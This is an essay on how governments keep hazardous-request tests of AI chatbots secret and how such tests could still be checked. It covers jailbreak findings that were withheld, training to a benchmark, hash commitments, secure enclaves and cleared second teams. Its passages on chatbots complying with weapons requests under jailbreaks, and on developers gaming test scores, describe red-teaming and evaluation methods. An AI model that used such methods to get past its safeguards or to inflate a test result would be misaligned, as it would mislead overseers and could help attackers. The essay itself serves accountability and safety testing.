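Classifying a cyber benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) acknowledges this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but objects that the order hides so much else. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Researchers and smaller companies won't be able to find out what the threshold is, how the agencies set it, or whether they apply it consistently.

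A reproducible test would also put the same model on the same side of the threshold each time the same agency ran it. For a model near the threshold, a small change in the questions or the software around the model could change the result. An agency could report how often repeated tests agree without revealing the questions, but the order doesn't require it to.

The White House has also withheld documents about the voluntary framework through which developers give agencies early access to their models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless sent a letter declining to produce key documents.

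If a government keeps the rules of a testing programme secret, and not only the questions, outsiders can't tell which models it should have tested, so they can't notice when a test is missing. Some rules may be sensitive, such as a threshold that reveals what the government considers dangerous. The reasons for hiding the steps of the process or each agency's responsibilities are less clear.

### The case for secrecy

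Anyone who successfully repeated GAO's test would end up with a plan for an attack. For hazardous requests, the conditions that let scientists reproduce a result also let others misuse it. Scientists in most fields can publish their materials and accept that a few people will waste them. A published set of weapons prompts and correct answers could help someone kill many people, and making a compliance rate easier to check does not justify that risk.

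Publishing the chatbots' answers is dangerous even though the information in them is already public. GAO concluded that the material was not new, but was still concerned about how the chatbots had assembled it, and publishing the answers would give readers the assembled version. Publication is also irreversible, whereas an institute can release a withheld prompt later if it proves harmless. Waiting is therefore the safer choice when experts disagree about how dangerous a prompt is.

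Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the report at all, but that staying silent would have been like putting one's head in the sand. GAO published a warning useful to legislators and developers but left out the parts most useful to an attacker.

Secret prompts can also make a test more accurate, because they are harder to train on. Once a developer has trained its model to refuse a published set of prompts, anyone can rerun the test and get the same result, but that result no longer shows how the model treats requests it hasn't seen.

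Keeping prompts secret stops a developer from training on them only if the developer doesn't have them, which is hard to ensure when the test runs on the developer's own service. OpenAI replayed GAO's requests, so it must have had them, either from GAO or from its own records. The public couldn't see the requests, even though it was the only party that certainly couldn't train a model on them. Keeping prompts out of publications still protects them from other developers and from ending up in training data by accident.

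Another argument for secrecy is that companies would share less if institutes published more. Because early access is voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing report may withhold its next model, give the testers less time, or stop explaining how its safeguards work. The public could then learn less than it would from an institute that tests everything but keeps some results private. Confidential feedback also gives a company time to fix a weakness before attackers learn about it.

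There is little evidence for this effect. The two institutes published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, including high compliance rates under jailbreaks, and Anthropic later renegotiated its agreement with CAISI instead of leaving. When the White House restricted CAISI's public work, OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving the center's power, according to Hindustan Times. But several of CAISI's published evaluations had made American models look better than Chinese ones, so this support doesn't show how companies would react to a series of unfavourable reports about their own products.

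### What each argument covers

Each of these arguments justifies withholding only some things. The entries in the table are judgements about a typical test of hazardous requests.

| Withheld item | Could publication help attackers? | Could developers train to it? | Might companies share less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Full answers | Yes | A little | Sometimes |
| Ways past the safeguards | Yes, until developers fix the weakness | Yes, though a fix may be welcome | Sometimes |
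| Model names | Somewhat, while the weakness remains | No | Yes, for unreleased models |
| Overall compliance rates | Hardly | No | Yes, if the model is named |
| Rates for narrow topics | Yes, if they reveal a weak spot | A little | Yes, if the model is named |
| Number of requests, dates and general grading rules | No | Hardly | Rarely |
| Rules for choosing which models to test | Hardly | No | Rarely |

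GAO's decision to withhold its prompts, techniques and the most dangerous details is easy to defend. Hiding which chatbot produced which plan was reasonable in spring, when the name could have directed an attacker to the most helpful one. By November all four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards. That weakens the case for hiding the names, though an attacker might still find an old weakness. Naming the chatbots could also have encouraged rankings that GAO agreed its test didn't support.

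The reported halt to CAISI's publications is much harder to defend on these grounds, because it applied to model assessments in general. A compliance rate for a broad category reveals almost nothing to an attacker and gives a developer nothing to train on. The need to keep companies willing to share their models is a reason for caution about publishing results on unreleased American models, but not on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A short pause while officials decide how to protect classified information would be understandable. But the order is about cyber capability and doesn't explain why CAISI should also stop publishing results on biological requests.

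Governments also withhold results for reasons unrelated to public safety. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. None of this work was specifically about CBRN, and NIST never published the report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. Public safety could have justified withholding some of the 139 methods, but not the number of systems that failed or the finding that parts of NIST's own framework were too vague to use.

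When a report is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the result was dangerous or embarrassing. Officials with good reasons for secrecy are therefore worse off when they don't explain which reason applies to which item. An institute could say that it tested a named model on biological requests in June and is withholding the rate until the developer has fixed a weakness. This would not help an attacker who didn't already suspect the weakness, and everyone else would learn that the test took place and that there is a result to ask for later.

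## Checking a secret test without publishing it

An institute can have a restricted test checked without making the prompts public. A second cleared team can repeat the test, or a neutral body can run it for every developer. The institute can also make later changes to the test detectable, hide the prompts from the developer, and publish everything except the hazardous material. Ordinary readers still couldn't rerun the test, but more people could catch a mistake or a dishonest result.

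### Repeating the test with a second cleared team

A second team could put the same prompts to the same model and grade the replies itself. It could find errors that outsiders can't, such as a filter that someone forgot to switch on. The two teams should run the test in the same week, because developers change their safeguards without renaming the model.

The second team's graders should work blind, without knowing which model wrote a reply or how the first team scored it.

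The teams also need to measure how far their graders agree, and a simple percentage can mislead. Suppose two graders read 200 replies. Each marks 18 as compliance, but they agree on only 12 of those, so they dispute another 12 replies. They still agree on 188 of the 200, or 94%, because most replies are obvious refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Two graders who each marked 9% of replies at random would agree 83.6% of the time (0.09² + 0.91²), so

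kappa = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.63

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Depending on how the teams settle the 12 disputed replies, the compliance rate could be anywhere from 6% to 12%.

Government institutes have repeated one another's tests, though not on hazardous requests. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B in late 2024. On a public set of school maths problems, the US institute measured 96.4% accuracy, the UK institute 94.8% and the Singapore institute 89.9%. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

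Scores on a reading-comprehension test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, mainly because the American team had spent more time on its instructions to the model, not because of a bug.

Three expert teams differed by more than six points on school maths, where nobody disputes the right answers, so teams judging whether a reply helps with a weapon will probably differ by more. The institutes resolved the maths discrepancy by exchanging transcripts, which restricted access makes difficult.

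The network's later exercises did not fill this gap. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that the third exercise tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

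UK AISI and CAISI have worked together more closely, but testing a model jointly doesn't necessarily mean that one team repeats the other's test. When they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both used HarmBench, but with different jailbreaks and scoring. AISI records that they also evaluated OpenAI's o1 together in December 2024, and NIST reports that they later looked for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. There appears to be no published case of a second cleared team repeating a CBRN compliance test.

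If the prompts were unrealistic, a second team that repeated the test with them would get the same misleading rate as the first and would not discover the problem. To check whether the prompts are realistic, the second team would have to write its own from the same general description and compare the results on both sets.

### A test set that no developer sees

NIST has tested face-recognition software on hidden photographs for two decades. According to NIST, its 2006 evaluation tested everyone's software with the same method and the same dataset, which developers had not seen. Under NIST's instructions for one such test, developers first run their software on a set of validation images to check that it works, then encrypt it, sign it and send it to NIST. NIST runs the software on the hidden photographs and publishes each product's accuracy under its developer's name.

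NIST (2020) describes a main dataset of 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, which developers could not use for training or testing. The report notes that one smaller set wasn't truly hidden because it came from the internet. Hazardous requests aren't truly hidden either if testers copy them from public forums or textbooks.

NIST also limits developers to one submission every four months in its test of searching for a face in a large collection (NIST, 2021). Without a limit, a developer could submit many times and get a better score by luck. Suppose a company submitted 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true compliance rate of 9%, to a test of 200 requests. If the scores varied independently, the lowest of the 20 would average about 5%, and the company could advertise that score.

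Hidden test sets can also work with material that nobody may share. In 2016 NIST ran a face-recognition evaluation on images relevant to child exploitation. NIST planned to give participants interim results, publish a final report, and let developers take part anonymously. The developers could improve their software without possessing the images.

NIST's face-recognition testing is a less helpful precedent for leading chatbots. Face-recognition companies send NIST their software, but AI developers usually keep their best models on their own systems, so the developers receive every test prompt. Deciding whether a chatbot complied with a request also takes judgement, whereas a face match is either right or wrong, and hiding the test set doesn't make that judgement reliable.

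CAISI already has some of the material for such testing, including the DualChem questions and the private biological queries it put to GLM-5.2. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject and that Scale could build similar tests in other fields. There is still no standing programme that tests every major model on the same hidden requests and publishes the results on a schedule.

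NIST still tests face recognition this way. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on a March 2026 results update, which followed one in January. Companies have a commercial reason to take part because, as Biometric Update explains elsewhere, a NIST evaluation is expected or required for many public and private contracts. Governments also buy chatbots, and could ask for a compliance result before signing a contract.

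### Fixing the test in advance

Keeping a test set secret leaves outsiders unsure whether the testers changed it after seeing the results. An institute that dislikes a compliance rate of 9% could drop the ten prompts that produced the most embarrassing answers, or stop counting partial answers as compliance.

A cryptographic hash can make such changes detectable. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, which is always 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common hash function. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find a second file with the same string.

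Before testing, the institute puts its prompts, scoring rules and planned analysis into one file and publishes the file's hash, which is called a commitment. After the test, a cleared auditor reads the file, computes the hash again and compares it with the published one. If they match, the test is the one the institute fixed in advance. The institute should add a long random string to the file before hashing, or someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and look for a match.

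The institute could also hash each prompt separately, with its own random string, and publish all the hashes. If it later released one harmless prompt and its random string, anyone could confirm that the prompt had been in the original test, without learning anything about the others.

A commitment doesn't show that the test was good, because an institute can commit to a set of unrealistic questions. It could also commit to five tests and report only the one with the most convenient result, unless it has to list every commitment in a public register and account for each. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the testers sent those prompts to the model or recorded its answers honestly.

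In a report on fingerprint software, NIST (2026) already publishes a hash of each file that the developer supplied, so that others can identify the version it tested. The hashes use MD5, an old function that is adequate for catching accidental changes. A commitment needs a stronger function, because a cheat can construct two files with the same MD5 hash. The international network's maths exercise also led the institutes to discuss registering experiments in advance and agreeing how to report negative results. No institute appears to have published a commitment for a CBRN compliance test, even though doing so would take almost no time or money.

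#### Publishing the questions and hiding the answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a different use of hashing, for testing what a model knows. Experts write questions on a sensitive subject and hash the correct answers. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers. An auditor, who never sees the answers in plain text, keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes match, then publishes those questions and their hashes. Anyone can test a model by hashing its answer and checking whether it matches the published hash. A person who doesn't already know the answer learns little from the hash.

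Because changing one character changes the hash, the method works only for questions with a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer also has to be hard to guess. Bricman suggests slowing attackers down with a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. But if the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, an attacker could try them all in a week on one core, or in under two hours on 100. A language model could shorten the search by ranking the candidates so that the attacker tries the most likely ones first.

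Hashmarks are a poor fit for compliance tests. Two helpful replies to the same request will almost never match character for character, so their hashes won't match either. The method also requires publishing the questions, and a realistic question may itself be hazardous.

### Running the test where neither side sees the other's material

AI developers won't hand over their models, and testers don't want to hand over their prompts. A secure enclave could solve this problem. An enclave is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a tester and a developer can share one.

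The two sides first agree on the software the enclave will run. The enclave's chip then produces a signed hash of the software that is running, and each side compares it with the hash of the agreed software. If they match, the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the prompts, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the results only to the people both sides named in advance, and shuts down.

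The developer may not want to reveal the code that runs its model. The tester can approve hidden parts of that code without reading them if it can verify that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

#### From stand-ins to a real model

AISI took part in an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose. The trial used no confidential material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Transferring the material and running the computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test.

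In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced the first such test on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test with prompts from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

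This is the closest public example of secure computation with hazardous requests, although its prompts came from a general safety benchmark and are probably much milder than those a weapons specialist would write. It also produced no public figure for how often the model complied. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the replies from its test, then gave Google a confidential report.

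Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. Google could not replace all of its proprietary code in time, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could check. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm what it does. And Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

That last point matters most because an enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. Here the cloud company was also the developer AVERI was hiding its prompts from. An institute with classified prompts would still need approved computers, and would presumably want ones the developer doesn't run.

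An enclave that worked perfectly would stop the developer from training on the prompts, so testers could reuse them for years and run the same paired items on each new model. But outsiders still couldn't check the grading or make anyone publish the result. The model in the enclave might also lack the product's filters and account monitoring. And to let the developer fix a failure, the tester would have to describe it without giving away the prompt.

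A customer also cannot tell whether the model answering today is the one that was tested. Participants in a verification workshop discussed ways to prove which version of a model is running, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of the workshop, describes this as feasible with current methods.

CAISI is also studying the technique. On 27 March 2026 it announced a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI systems when the models, data or benchmarks have to stay confidential, including for national-security reasons. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives workplace productivity gains as an example of what the research could help measure, but it announces no CBRN test and reports no results. Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method is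 particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies, so a developer at least accepts the idea.

### Publishing everything except the hazard

An institute can also publish the broad results for everyone, let cleared reviewers see the prompts, and release some items later. This helps ordinary readers more than an enclave does, because it gives them numbers to compare. The table is a sample report on an imaginary chatbot. All its figures are invented, and the grading figures come from the example of the two graders above.

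| Published item | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | Model X, version 2.1, tested 3–7 May | To match the result to a product |
| Access | Standard paid account | Other accounts may have different filters |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and filters on; account suspension off | To know which protections the rate covers |
| Requests | 200 single questions, no jailbreak, each asked once | To avoid comparing unlike tests |
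| Compliance, all requests | 18 of 200, or 9% (95% interval 6% to 14%) | To see the rate and its precision |
| Biology | 6 of 120, or 5% (2% to 10%) | An average can hide a weak field |
| Chemistry | 12 of 80, or 15% (9% to 24%) | As above |
| Grading | Two blind graders; 94% agreement, kappa 0.63; a third grader settled 12 disputed replies, 6 as compliance | To see how far the rate depends on judgement |
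| Second team | 15 of 200 on the same requests | To see whether the result held up |
| Commitment | Hash published on 1 May | To rule out later changes to the test |
| Withheld | Prompts, replies and narrow topics, because they are hazardous | To know what exists and why it is secret |

An attacker would learn little from this report beyond the fact that the chatbot is more willing to help with chemistry. If that seems too revealing, the institute could delay publishing the rates for the two subjects. An institute that also tested sanitized versions of the requests could add a correction for public benchmarks.

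Government reports rarely include this much detail. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access to the model. It recommends reporting who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. To address integrity, a government institute could state whether the developer or a political office was able to change the report before publication.

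A Canadian government page, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says that disclosure should let other evaluators replicate a test or its methods "where feasible". When a test uses hazardous requests, they will usually be able to replicate only the methods.

Old test requests are harder to release than old exam questions, because a request that would help someone make a chemical weapon is still dangerous after an institute stops using it. The institute could release prompts that experts now consider harmless, along with the models' refusals, and keep the rest for cleared researchers. But the released prompts would be the mildest ones, and readers might wrongly conclude that the whole test was mild.

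### Who would do the checking, and at what cost

Most of these measures depend on a qualified outsider with clearance. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed some candidates for this role on 9 October 2026. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, concerns the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors.

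She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centers work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict their outside work, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria by which companies qualify as "trusted partners" with early access to powerful models, because the order gives none.

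Liu's proposal covers cyber capability, but the same arrangement could work for CBRN compliance. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories are research centers of this type, and one laboratory could repeat a test that another designed without sending nuclear information abroad. The centers would be independent of developers but not of the government that pays them, so they would be better able to catch a technical error than to resist political pressure to suppress a result.

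Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts. That is plausible for computers and buildings, but less convincing for the few people who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would work, since the institutes already compete for them. An earlier memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, says the government's current capacity is insufficient and calls for dedicated high-security computing and specialist staff.

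If an expert needs 20 minutes per reply, grading 200 replies takes about 67 hours. Two graders on each of two teams would need about 267 hours in total, or nearly seven working weeks, for one model. To save time, the second team could grade only the replies that the first team's graders disagreed on and a random sample of 50 others, which would take one expert about 21 hours. The random sample is essential because the first team's graders may have made the same mistake on replies they agreed on.

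Developers could pay for outside checks, but then they might choose lenient checkers. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested pooling money from the industry, or a rule that companies "can pay but not select". AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test.

The most serious objection to a second team is that the prompts could leak. Every additional person who reads them could lose them, copy them or talk about them, and a second set of computers gives intruders another target. An institute can reduce the risk by bringing the second team to its own secure rooms instead of sending the prompts out. Publishing a hash and a table of counts doesn't require anyone else to read the prompts, so an institute could do that first while it looks for a second team.
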